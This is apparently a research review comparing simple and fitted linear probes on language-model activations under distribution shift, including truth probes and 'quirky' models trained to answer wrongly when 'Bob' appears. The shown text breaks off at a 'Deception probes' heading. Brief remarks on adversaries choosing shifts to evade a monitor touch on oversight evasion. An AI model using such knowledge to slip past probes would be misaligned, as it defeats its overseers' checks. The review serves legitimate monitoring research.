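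The difference in means can also rely on a shortcut. Its weight on the shortcut depends on how often the shortcut matches the label, whereas the maximum-margin weight depends on whether the shortcut helps with the hardest examples. In the invented case, suppose the genuine value averages 1. If the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, the difference-in-means probe gives the genuine value a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0.9. After the reversal, it misclassifies everything with a genuine value below 0.9, which is worse than the maximum-margin probe. If the shortcut matches the label only 60% of the time and the hardest examples stay the same, the weights are 1 and 0.2, and the difference-in-means probe does better.

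Nagarajan and colleagues also study an even simpler dataset, where the genuine feature is exactly +1 or −1 and there are no hard examples. They find that the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, but gradient descent stopped after a finite time still uses it. At the start, all examples have equal weight in the gradient, so the first step follows the average of activation times label, which for two classes of equal size is the direction of the difference in means. This step gives the shortcut some weight, which later steps remove only at the slow logarithmic rate. To check the effect in neural networks, they copied the images on which the shortcut agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks then relied on the shortcut more, even though the copies added no new hard examples.

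The maximum-margin account explains why a fitted probe can fail on data that a genuine feature separates perfectly. Whether a simple probe would fail less depends on the shortcut, and for real detectors, only experiments can show whether it does.

### Picking the best of a hundred probes

Suppose a developer trains 100 probes, varying the layer, the random starting point and the settings. Their true in-distribution AUROCs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A validation set with about 100 examples per class adds random error with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.022. The highest of 100 random draws lies, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 0.956. Only a fifth of the variance in the measured scores is real, however, and so is only a fifth of the winner's lead. Its true AUROC is about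 0.911. (This treats the errors as independent. Probes scored on the same examples share some of their luck, which makes the inflation smaller.)

The lucky part of the winner's score does not lower its performance on new data, because luck on one validation set is unrelated to performance elsewhere. The part that reflects real in-distribution performance can go with better or worse transfer. Suppose the 100 probes' transfer AUROCs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If true in-distribution performance and transfer performance have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected transfer AUROC is 0.822. With no correlation it is 0.800, the same as for a probe picked at random, and with a correlation of −0.5 it is 0.778. Selection nearly always inflates the reported score, but it lowers transfer only when what helps on the validation set hurts elsewhere, as in the datasets of Teney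 and colleagues but not in the Gemini work.

Careful tuning can also do harm when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 synthetic datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on every one. At each step, an optimizer adjusted the settings to reduce the cross-validation error, the average error on parts of the training data held out in turn. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error, which they could compute because they had generated the data, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then rose as the settings began to fit quirks of the 64 examples. On standard benchmarks, the effect was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. A comparison between a simple probe and a heavily tuned one can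 therefore be wrong in either direction if the tuning and the final score use the same examples.

### From Fisher to difference in means

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two directions. Adding a constant k to every variance in the covariance table gives the direction

w = (S + kI)⁻¹d

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At k = 0 this is the Fisher direction. As k grows, the constant swamps the covariance, and w turns toward d. Statisticians call the method regularized discriminant analysis.

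When the noise along an axis has variance v, the Fisher direction divides the gap between the classes by v, and the regularized direction divides it by v + k. Regularization changes the result very little when v is much larger than k, but shrinks it greatly when v is much smaller. For example, a variance of 0.0001 multiplies the gap by 10,000 at k = 0 and by about 10 at k = 0.1. Estimation error does the most harm along these low-variance axes, which are also where a low-noise shortcut gets too much weight.

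In the formality example, with two features of variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 and d = (1, 0), the regularized weights are proportional to (1, −0.9/(1 + k)). The probe still subtracts the helper feature, but less of it than without regularization.

| k | AUROC at correlation 0.9, as in training | At correlation 0 | At correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | 0.948 | 0.700 | 0.649 |
| 0.1 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.655 |
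| 1 | 0.870 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| 9 | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.743 |
| No limit (difference in means) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Raising k from 0 to 0.1 loses 0.003 on familiar data and gains 0.008 if the correlation disappears. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 loses another 0.075 and gains 0.032, so a developer would want a definite reason to expect a shift before choosing k = 1.

Here the developer knows S, and the best k for familiar data is zero. When the covariance has to be estimated, an intermediate k can beat both extremes, even without a shift. Dobriban and Wager simulated 500 examples with 500 features, in which neighbouring features were correlated. Unregularized LDA did poorly. When the correlations were strong, a small positive k did very well because it kept most of the benefit of the corrections while avoiding the instability of the inverse.

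The penalty in logistic regression works similarly. A very strong penalty keeps the weights so small that every example has about the same influence on them, so the probe's direction is close to the difference in means if the classes are the same size. As the penalty shrinks to zero on separable data, the probe approaches the maximum-margin solution. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a strong penalty.

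In *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, Kim, Magnani and Boyd derive the same formula by guarding against a shift in the data. They assume that the averages are right but that the covariance of each class may differ from its estimate by up to k. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all entries. The largest possible variance of the score is then w·(S + kI)w, and the direction that does best in this worst case is (S + kI)⁻¹d. In this derivation, k is the largest change in covariance that the developer wants to guard against. If the correlation in the formality example drops from 0.9 to zero, two entries change by 0.9 each, so the size of the change is about 1.3.

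Kim and colleagues tested only part of what the theory covers. On sonar and radar data, their robust method clearly beat plain LDA with small training sets, but the advantage vanished as the sets grew. Because they split each dataset at random, the training and test data came from the same source, so the gain shows protection only against estimation error.

### Why cross-validation chooses too little regularization

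Developers usually set k, or the penalty, by cross-validation. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same correlations and shortcuts, and corrections that work in training work on them too. Cross-validation can therefore detect only one harm from weak regularization, estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows. With a very large dataset for the formality example, developers using cross-validation would choose a k close to zero and report an AUROC of 0.948, regardless of the correlation after deployment. Collecting more data from the same source thus moves the probe toward the Fisher direction without reducing the risk from a shift. For this reason, Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, advises regularizing more heavily than cross-validation suggests when the data may change.

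This advice suits shifts that weaken a correction, but some shifts strengthen it. If the correlation in the formality example rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the best probe subtracts 0.95 times the helper feature, more than the Fisher direction does. The formula gives this direction only when k is negative, about −0.05. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that such cases occur in ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalizes the squared size of the weights. When there are more examples than features, the best penalty is always positive without a shift, but it can be negative if the relation between features and outcome changes. Part of this result may not carry over to probes, because the error in ridge regression depends on the size of the predictions, while AUROC depends only on their order.

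*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) distinguishes tuning for the lowest error on the training source from tuning for the lowest error on the shifted one. Tuning for the shifted source requires labelled data from it. A developer without that data has to guess k from the kind of shift that seems likely.

### A worst-case argument for the difference in means

In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Nora Belrose gave an argument that singles out the difference in means for steering and doesn't refer to noise or sample size. It was meant to explain why adding this direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour so reliably.

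The argument has five premises. First, the model reads the concept from its activations with a linear score, β·x plus a constant, and the developer doesn't know β. Second, the developer's labels may be noisy, or may mark a slightly different concept from the one the model uses, such as what people believe to be true. Third, the model's score still predicts these imperfect labels better than any constant guess. Fourth, the loss used for this comparison is convex and falls as the score moves toward the correct side, as the usual classification losses do. Fifth, the developer intervenes by adding a fixed vector u to the activation.

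The first four premises imply that β·d is positive, where d is the difference in means under the imperfect labels. Suppose β·d were zero or negative. Then the model's average score would be no higher for examples labeled positive than for the others. With a convex loss, replacing each score with its class average can't increase the loss. Since the two averages are equal or in the wrong order, some constant guess would do at least as well as they do, and so at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the third premise.

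Conversely, any β with a positive β·d satisfies the third premise after suitable rescaling. The labels therefore establish only that β·d is positive.

Adding u changes the model's score by β·u. This change is positive for every possible β if u points along d, but any other direction gives a negative change for some possible β. In the formality example, d = (1, 0) and the Fisher direction is (1, −0.9). If the model's own readout is β = (1, 2), adding d raises the score by 1, but adding the Fisher direction lowers it by 0.8 (1 − 1.8 = −0.8), so the developer has pushed the model the wrong way.

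The result guarantees only the sign of the effect, which can be arbitrarily small if β is almost perpendicular to d. It also assumes that d is known exactly and allows for every β on the correct side, however implausible. If the developer knew β, the best vector to add would be β itself.

The argument gives no guarantee for detection. A steering vector has to move one unknown score in the right direction, while a detector has to separate two groups of responses despite the noise within each group. The proof doesn't include the covariance that describes this noise, or a change of data source. A similar argument for transfer would have to assume that the new difference in means has a positive dot product with the old one, which is the same as assuming that the old difference-in-means probe still ranks responses better than chance. Belrose's post mentions findings that difference-in-means probes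 hold up well under distribution shift, but leaves their explanation to future work.

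## Earlier evidence from credit scoring, forecasting and image recognition

Twenty years ago, statisticians were already debating simple and heavily fitted classifiers, partly using evidence from bank loans. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that elaborate methods improve little on older ones, and that changes in the population can erase the improvement.

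### Simple rules and changing borrowers

Part of the argument is that adding predictors brings diminishing returns, because each new predictor mostly repeats the earlier ones. If every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with each other predictor, then by Hand's formula the first explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4.

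Results on real datasets were similar. Hand chose ten at random and compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) on each with the lowest in the literature. LDA achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the largest class, and more than 90% on seven of the ten. On the Segmentation dataset, guessing is wrong 76% of the time, LDA 8.3% and the best method 1.4%.

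Even among linear rules, the exact weights often matter little. If all predictors are on the same scale and no weight is negative, the correlation between any weighted score and the plain average of the predictors is at least the smallest row average in the predictors' correlation table. For ten predictors that all correlate with each other at 0.6, that minimum is 0.64. This guarantee doesn't cover the formality example, where the Fisher direction's advantage comes entirely from a negative weight.

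To study change over time, Hand used records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year unsecured loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The records held 17 predictors, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad risks. Hand fitted two rules to every second customer among the first 5,000. One was LDA, which counts as the simple tool here because 2,500 customers are plenty for estimating the covariance of 17 predictors. The other was a decision tree, which splits customers into ever smaller groups, one predictor at a time. Hand then applied both rules to the remaining customers up to the 60,000th, weighting errors so that the rare bad risks counted as much in total as the good ones.

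The tree began with a lower cost than LDA, but its lead shrank as the customers changed, most visibly from about the 40,000th. The bank can't be sure who is a good risk until the two years are over, so by the time it had outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it would be assessing roughly the 40,000th. The tree would therefore enter service just as its advantage was disappearing. The tree's performance worsened more than LDA's, but it didn't clearly fall behind, and this evidence comes from one tree at one bank.

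Friedman, replying to Hand, agreed that populations change but disagreed that older methods are safer. A developer who expects change can regularize most modern methods more heavily, whereas an older method's form fixes its amount of regularization. That amount can be too little, as with plain linear discriminant analysis (LDA) when predictors far outnumber examples. A few mislabelled cases can also badly distort LDA's covariance estimate.

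Friedman also interpreted the ten datasets differently, noting that LDA's error rate was at least 45% above the best method's on six of them and nearly six times as high on Segmentation. If a machine that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. Friedman added that error rates can hide the benefit of flexible methods, because a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of a boundary. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, which is a more demanding task.

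Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, accepted the advice to regularize more heavily but pointed out that without knowing how much to regularize, there is no reason to expect a heavily regularized modern method to beat a simple one. Hand also doubted that any single demonstration could settle whether simple methods do better. If linear discriminant analysis (LDA) beat a complex model under some dramatic change in the data, critics could build a more elaborate model for that change and beat LDA. Simplicity would help mainly with changes that nobody had anticipated.

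For linear probes, the two positions are close, because the difference in means is the most heavily regularized version of the Fisher direction. They differ on how much to regularize when there is no data from the new source.

### Equal weights in prediction and investment

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared regression with rules that give every predictor the same weight. The equal-weight rules only required people to put the predictors on one scale and choose the direction of each one's effect. In predicting teachers' later ratings of graduate students, the equal-weight rule had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Regression reached 0.54 on the students used to fit it but only 0.38 on others. On new cases, equal weights also predicted students' grades better (0.60 versus 0.57), but regression was better at distinguishing neurotic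 from psychotic patients (0.46 versus 0.34). The new cases came from the same source as the fitting data, so estimation error is enough to explain why regression did worse on the first two tasks.

Investors face the same problem. The classic optimized portfolio uses the Fisher formula, with the assets' expected returns in place of the difference in means. Investors measure its success by the Sharpe ratio, a signal-to-noise ratio equal to the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

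*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimizing methods with a rule that splits money equally among the assets. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven datasets. On portfolios of American industry sectors, the classic optimized portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to fit it, against 0.19 for equal weights. Its ratio on later months was 0.08.

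The researchers showed that the classic method can lose to equal weights even when the market behaves the same way in later months as in earlier ones. In calculations where the market's average returns and covariance never changed, the method needed about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50, while investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

### An antenna that cancels its own signal

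An adaptive antenna array combines the recordings of several antennas to pick up a signal from one direction and suppress interference from others. Its weights are R⁻¹a, where R is the covariance of the recordings and a is the pattern that a signal from the chosen direction should produce across the antennas. If a is slightly wrong, the real signal doesn't quite match the expected pattern, so the weights cancel it as if it were interference from a neighbouring direction.

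Suppose there is no interference and a perfectly aimed array has a signal-to-noise power ratio of 100. An aiming error that lowers a non-adaptive array's ratio to 99 would lower an adaptive array's ratio to about 1.

Engineers repair this by adding a constant to the diagonal of R, a method called diagonal loading. *Robust Adaptive Beamforming* (Cox, Zeskind and Owen, 1987) derived it from a limit on how much the weights may amplify noise. In the example, a constant of 9 times the noise power restores the ratio to 45, and a constant of 99 times restores it to 96. Diagonal loading also weakens the suppression of real interference.

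This is the regularized Fisher formula with a in place of d. The antenna's problem is more severe than a probe's because R includes the wanted signal, whereas the within-class covariance excludes the difference between the classes.

### Thousands of image classifiers on one line

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from image recognition. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar images and on images from other sources. They converted each accuracy into the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and plotted the two converted values for each model against each other.

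Across 1,060 models, accuracy on a newly collected imitation of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, rose almost linearly with accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself (R² = 0.995). The relationship was nearly as close for satellite images from later years (R² = 0.984). Accuracy was usually lower on the new images, but the models that did best on the original images also did best on the new ones.

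The researchers also varied model size, regularization, training length and the amount of training data. Each change moved models along the line, so if longer training raised the score on familiar data, it also raised the score on new data. For these shifts, the results contradict both a reversal and the claim that transfer falls as fitting increases. They don't rule out a wider gap between the two scores, since the line can rise even if better models lose more on new data.

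Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on two Gaussian classes with equal noise in every direction. After the shift, the averages are α times as far apart, the standard deviation of the noise is γ times as large, and the averages have also moved in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

z on new data ≈ (α/γ) × z on familiar data

The random movement hardly matters when there are many features, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to any particular set of weights. With α/γ = 0.7, an accuracy of 0.85 falls to 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.95 falls to 0.88.

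Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on Gaussian data. Better image models correctly classify nearly every image that weaker ones do. They compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For every pair, the chance that the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong was below 9%, and for three quarters of the pairs it was below 5%. A better model therefore mostly keeps the weaker model's correct answers and adds more. If the shift to new data makes each set of added images more or less common by a similar factor, gains that are equal on the old data will also be roughly equal to each other on the new data.

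Mania and Sra's guarantee requires both conditions. Consider three models with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If their successes are perfectly nested, a shift as large as the one between ImageNet and its re-collected version can move the middle model at most 0.055 off the line through the other two. If they err independently, a shift of that size can move it 0.163 off. A shift that changes some batches much more than others can move even nested models off the line. Mania and Sra do not explain why the models are so similar.

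### Where the line breaks

The Gaussian explanation predicts one exception. If the shift adds noise with a different shape from the noise in training, some classifiers lose more accuracy than others. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

The same rule holds for the Fisher probe in the formality example. Adding noise of variance k in every direction turns the covariance S into S + kI, so the regularized direction with that k is exactly the best one for the new data. Miller and colleagues report that penalizing large weights improves robustness to this shift.

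Breast-cancer tissue slides were a second exception. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. On the same dataset, Teney and colleagues retrained only the last linear layer of ten pretrained copies of a neural network, using ten random starting points and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, the classifiers that were more accurate at familiar hospitals were less accurate at the new one, and the number of passes accounted for most of this pattern.

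The differences in accuracy on familiar data were small. When the researchers used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features, they obtained a wider range. Across that range, as accuracy on familiar data increased, accuracy on the new hospital's data first rose and then fell. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten copies and kept only classifiers trained for ten passes. This is much like comparing finished models in an ordinary benchmark, so earlier studies could have missed the pattern.

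This experiment supports the claim that transfer falls as fitting increases. It includes no simple tool, such as the difference in means, so it doesn't show that a fitted tool can beat a simple one on familiar data and then do worse on new data. Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets with standard networks and training methods, so the effect may not require a frozen network.

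Averages over a large test set can hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. Across all 71,433 images from a new hospital system, the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the new images, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the subset.

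The figure is less surprising than it sounds because an optimizer had searched for images that would make the correlation as low as possible. But Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that the search hadn't used, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The search could find a subset with a clearly negative correlation covering about half of a collection of online comments, but only 6% of a collection of sketches. Such subsets show that better models can share a weakness, but not that a naturally occurring shift would consist mostly of those examples.

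### The kind of shift

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) separated two kinds of change in data about people and traffic. In one, the mix of inputs changes, for example because more of the people are old. In the other, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, perhaps because an unrecorded factor has changed. They trained 22 algorithms, each with many settings, and estimated how much of the accuracy loss came from the second kind of change.

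| Shift | Share of the loss from changed outcomes | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
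| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |

The line is much clearer in the first two rows. A low R² means that accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. This is a weaker finding than that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a linear trend for this kind of data, but the trend is across datasets, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted each pair of sources separately. Part of the TableShift trend may therefore come from some tasks being easy on both familiar and new data.

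A change in outcomes is harmful when it runs against a feature the classifier uses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) makes this precise for linear classifiers. Three conditions together are enough to break the trend: the classifier gives some weight to irrelevant features, the shift on average moves those features against their weights, and the classifier separates examples by only a small margin. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian explanation, by contrast, the shift's direction is random and unrelated to the weights. They note that their result fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the shift, and people trying to evade a monitor do something close to that.

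The evidence for the line may also depend on which shifts researchers have chosen to study. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and proves that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks it examines still show the line, so the paper concludes that they fail to test the problem they were built for. The same results could also mean that harmful shifts in shortcuts are uncommon in practice, and the benchmarks alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

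A developer can check for the line without labels from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires only their predictions. Across eight datasets, agreement on new data followed agreement on familiar data closely when accuracy showed a strong line, and only weakly when it did not.

### Better representations or a different last step

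The models on Miller and colleagues' lines often extract different features from an image, and features that capture objects better can help on both old and new images. By contrast, two probes on the same activations receive identical features and differ only in their final weights, like the classifiers within each of Teney and colleagues' frozen networks.

Miller and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, without fitting anything to CIFAR-10. These networks formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the original and re-collected images. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to CIFAR-10 using features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, the result lay nearer to the ordinary line than CLIP's predictions without such fitting. This suggests that fitting to data from one source contributes to the gap, although the re-collected images were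 also somewhat harder.

However, changing only the last step doesn't guarantee an inverse pattern. In Miller and colleagues' simulated Gaussian data, the accuracies of linear classifiers with different losses and penalties stayed on one line because the shift was unrelated to the differences between their weights. Two probes on the same activations can switch order only if the shift damages something that the more heavily fitted probe uses more.

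## Simple and fitted probes compared on the same activations

When two probes share a model, a layer and a training set, any difference in how well they transfer to new data must come from the estimator, the procedure that turns labelled activations into a direction. Few studies of language models make this comparison, and two of the best known reached weaker conclusions after the researchers added more models or tasks.

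### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark generated simple statements from templates, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and recorded the activations of LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, at the full stop. They wrote 1,496 statements about cities, 354 about Spanish words, 1,980 claiming that one number is larger than another, and 1,980 claiming that one is smaller. They made more datasets by inserting "not" or joining two city statements with "and" or "or". They also adapted three messier datasets from other researchers, which included ambiguous claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

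Each probe was trained on a random 80% of one dataset and tested on the remaining 20% and on the other datasets in full. In the October 2023 version of the study, probes trained on the city statements and their negations averaged 73% accuracy across the test sets with logistic regression and 86% with the difference in means. A third method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reached 84%. It uses pairs of opposite statements without labels, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart.

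The test was easier for all three methods because Marks and Tegmark shifted each dataset's activations to average zero before scoring it. A change that raised every score by the same amount therefore couldn't push statements across the threshold. A developer can make this shift in deployment only by collecting unlabelled activations from the new source, and it puts the threshold in the right place only if both classes are about equally common there.

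Marks and Tegmark used the plain difference in means only on new data, so the 13-point lead resembles a reversal but doesn't establish one. On familiar data they used LDA, which was about as accurate as logistic regression. The study therefore doesn't show how far the plain form trails on familiar data or how well LDA transfers to new data. In a later comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), a post by mishajw on the forum LessWrong, Marks confirmed that LDA does better than the difference in means on familiar data and transfers worse. This is a reversal, though the comment gives no figures.

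The study's 2024 version drops the claim that the difference in means transfers better. Marks and Tegmark had repeated the experiment on three sizes of a newer model, LLaMA-2. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference in means did worse than both logistic regression and CCS. On the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the methods did about equally well, with one exception. On the largest model, the difference in means did poorly after training on the city statements and their negations, the same training data that had given it the 13-point lead, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

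The choice of training statements mattered for every estimator in these experiments. In LLaMA-13B, the direction from false to true city statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite. In such cases, a difference in means computed from one kind of statement is no more useful on the other kind than a fitted probe. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, every method trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

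### Quirky models on one task

Mallen and colleagues published two versions of their comparison, using "quirky" models that make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt. The December 2023 version used one task, addition. When the prompt contains "Bob", a sum counts as true if its first digit is one too high, as in 27 + 48 = 85. The researchers trained probes on easy sums with "Alice" in the prompt, which the model answers truthfully, and tested them on hard sums with "Bob".

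Across eight models and three prompt wordings, the difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for LDA. The results differed between models. Six of the eight belong to Pythia, a family that EleutherAI built for research.

| Model | Logistic regression | Difference in means | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six Pythia models | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
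| Llama-2 7B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average of all eight | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The difference in means beat both fitted methods on every Pythia model, but LDA did slightly better on Mistral, and both fitted methods did much better on Llama-2. The Llama-2 result depended on the prompts. With a mixture of wordings, the difference in means had an AUROC of 0.60 and logistic regression 0.81. When the name came at the end of the prompt, the difference in means had 0.91 and logistic regression 0.88.

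A second result shows that a probe can score close to 0.81 on this task with very little fitting. Mallen and colleagues drew millions of random directions in the models' last layer and used Alice's easy sums only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". One in a hundred of these probes scored at least 0.80 on Bob's hard sums.

### The same test on twelve tasks

The 2024 version has 12 tasks, including telling whether a city is in the northern hemisphere and whether a review is positive. The researchers trained each of the eight models separately on each task, which gave 96 quirky models. Because some tasks are harder than others, they report the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

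share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the true answers, of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's wrong answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

The difference in means recovered 0.69 of the gap, logistic regression 0.68 and LDA 0.60, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.765, 0.761 and 0.734. The difference in means' lead in AUROC had shrunk from 0.07 to less than 0.01 over logistic regression, and from 0.08 to 0.03 over LDA.

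Results for individual tasks explain most of the change. The table shows nine of the 12 tasks. It leaves out capitals and authors, where the floor and ceiling were too close together for the share to mean much, and city populations, for which the researchers give no separate share.

| Task | Logistic regression | Difference in means | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
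| Multiplication | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Modular addition | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Squaring | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Northern hemisphere | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Science questions | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Review sentiment | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The difference in means beat logistic regression on all five arithmetic tasks and lost to it on the other four. The original version used addition, where the difference in means has its second-largest lead in the table. If the researchers had started with the hemisphere task, their first headline result would have favoured logistic regression by about as much. The five arithmetic tasks are also too similar to count as five independent results.

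Mallen and colleagues also measured the test's two shifts separately. The difference in means transferred better than logistic regression and LDA from easy to hard questions, but logistic regression was ahead when the shift was from truthful to untruthful prompts. The near tie in the combined test is therefore partly due to these two effects offsetting each other.

The ranking of the probes also depended on how the researchers made the models quirky. In the main experiment they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. On the seven models they also trained in full, the difference in means fell from 0.68 to 0.57 and LDA from 0.59 to 0.55, but logistic regression fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. On Mistral 7B alone, by contrast, the difference in means beat logistic regression under all three prompt styles, including by 0.74 to 0.63 with a single wording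 and by 0.78 to 0.57 with varied wordings that all ended in the same question.

Logistic regression on contrast pairs performed best overall, recovering 0.75. For each question, the researchers appended first "true" and then "false" as the answer, recorded the activations at both answers, and joined them into one vector of twice the length. The difference in means on the same joined vectors recovered 0.72. The extra input improved logistic regression by 0.07 and the difference in means by 0.03, so most of the winning method's advantage over ordinary logistic regression came from that input.

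Mallen and colleagues describe the difference in means as having a relatively poor AUROC on familiar data. Logistic regression therefore did better than the difference in means on familiar data but only matched it on new data, so its performance dropped more. LDA also did better on familiar data but was clearly worse on new data.

### How much the layer matters

The probes in the quirky study didn't necessarily read the same layer. For each method, the study used the earliest layer whose probe kept at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on familiar data. If the best layer scores 0.98 and chance is 0.5, that is the first layer to score at least 0.956. Two methods with different scores on familiar data can therefore use different layers, which may explain part of the difference between them.

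The researchers adopted the rule because probes on late layers often failed on Bob's prompts. The true answer and the model's output agree on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them can learn to predict either one. Probes on middle layers mostly predicted the true answer, even on Bob's prompts, but some on later layers predicted the model's output and reproduced Bob's errors. Supervised probes with the same AUROC on familiar data could therefore differ widely on Bob's hard questions.

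CCS and another unsupervised method rarely failed this way, and their transfer scores closely followed their familiar-data scores, like those of the image models studied by Miller and colleagues. But both methods recovered only 0.54 of the gap, and a method can be predictable on new data simply because it never does very well on familiar data.

The three supervised estimators performed almost equally well when used to detect Bob's prompts rather than to judge which answers were true. Mallen and colleagues combined a probe's scores from all layers and flagged a prompt when the combination looked unusual compared with Alice's easy questions. The average AUROC was 0.94 with logistic regression, 0.93 with the difference in means and 0.95 with LDA, so LDA's weaknesses as a truth probe didn't carry over to this task.

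### Fifteen hundred truth probes

*How well do truth probes generalise?* compares the most probes. It has 1,440, one for each combination of eight algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. Mishajw trained each probe on 400 questions and tested it on all 18 datasets, which range from number comparisons to film reviews and exam questions.

Recovered accuracy is a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. This measure is more lenient than the share recovered in the quirky study because it doesn't subtract chance. On a two-choice dataset where the best direct probe is right 62.5% of the time, random guessing is right 50% of the time and so recovers 80%. A reader raised this objection, and mishajw replied that the thresholds had seemed sensible on inspection. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%.

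To find the best probe, mishajw compared every pair of probes on the datasets that neither had trained on and counted wins. The winner used the difference in means, was trained on questions about the category of encyclopedia entries, and recovered 92.8% of accuracy on average. This is weak evidence for using the difference in means, because the winner was the best of 1,440 probes and changing its algorithm, layer or training data often gave nearly the same result.

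The averages over all probes of each type are more informative. They varied little among seven of the eight algorithms, while the eighth, LDA, transferred much worse. Among those seven, methods that used labels did somewhat better than methods that didn't. Logistic regression gained little from subtracting the average of all answers to the same question before fitting.

Mishajw suspected a bug, but the code called the LDA routine in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, and LDA did better than the difference in means on familiar data. Marks's comment confirmed this pattern. The post doesn't explain why LDA transfers poorly. One possible reason is that 400 training questions are far too few to estimate the covariance of activations with 5,120 entries, and scikit-learn's routine doesn't regularize that estimate by default.

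### Deception probes

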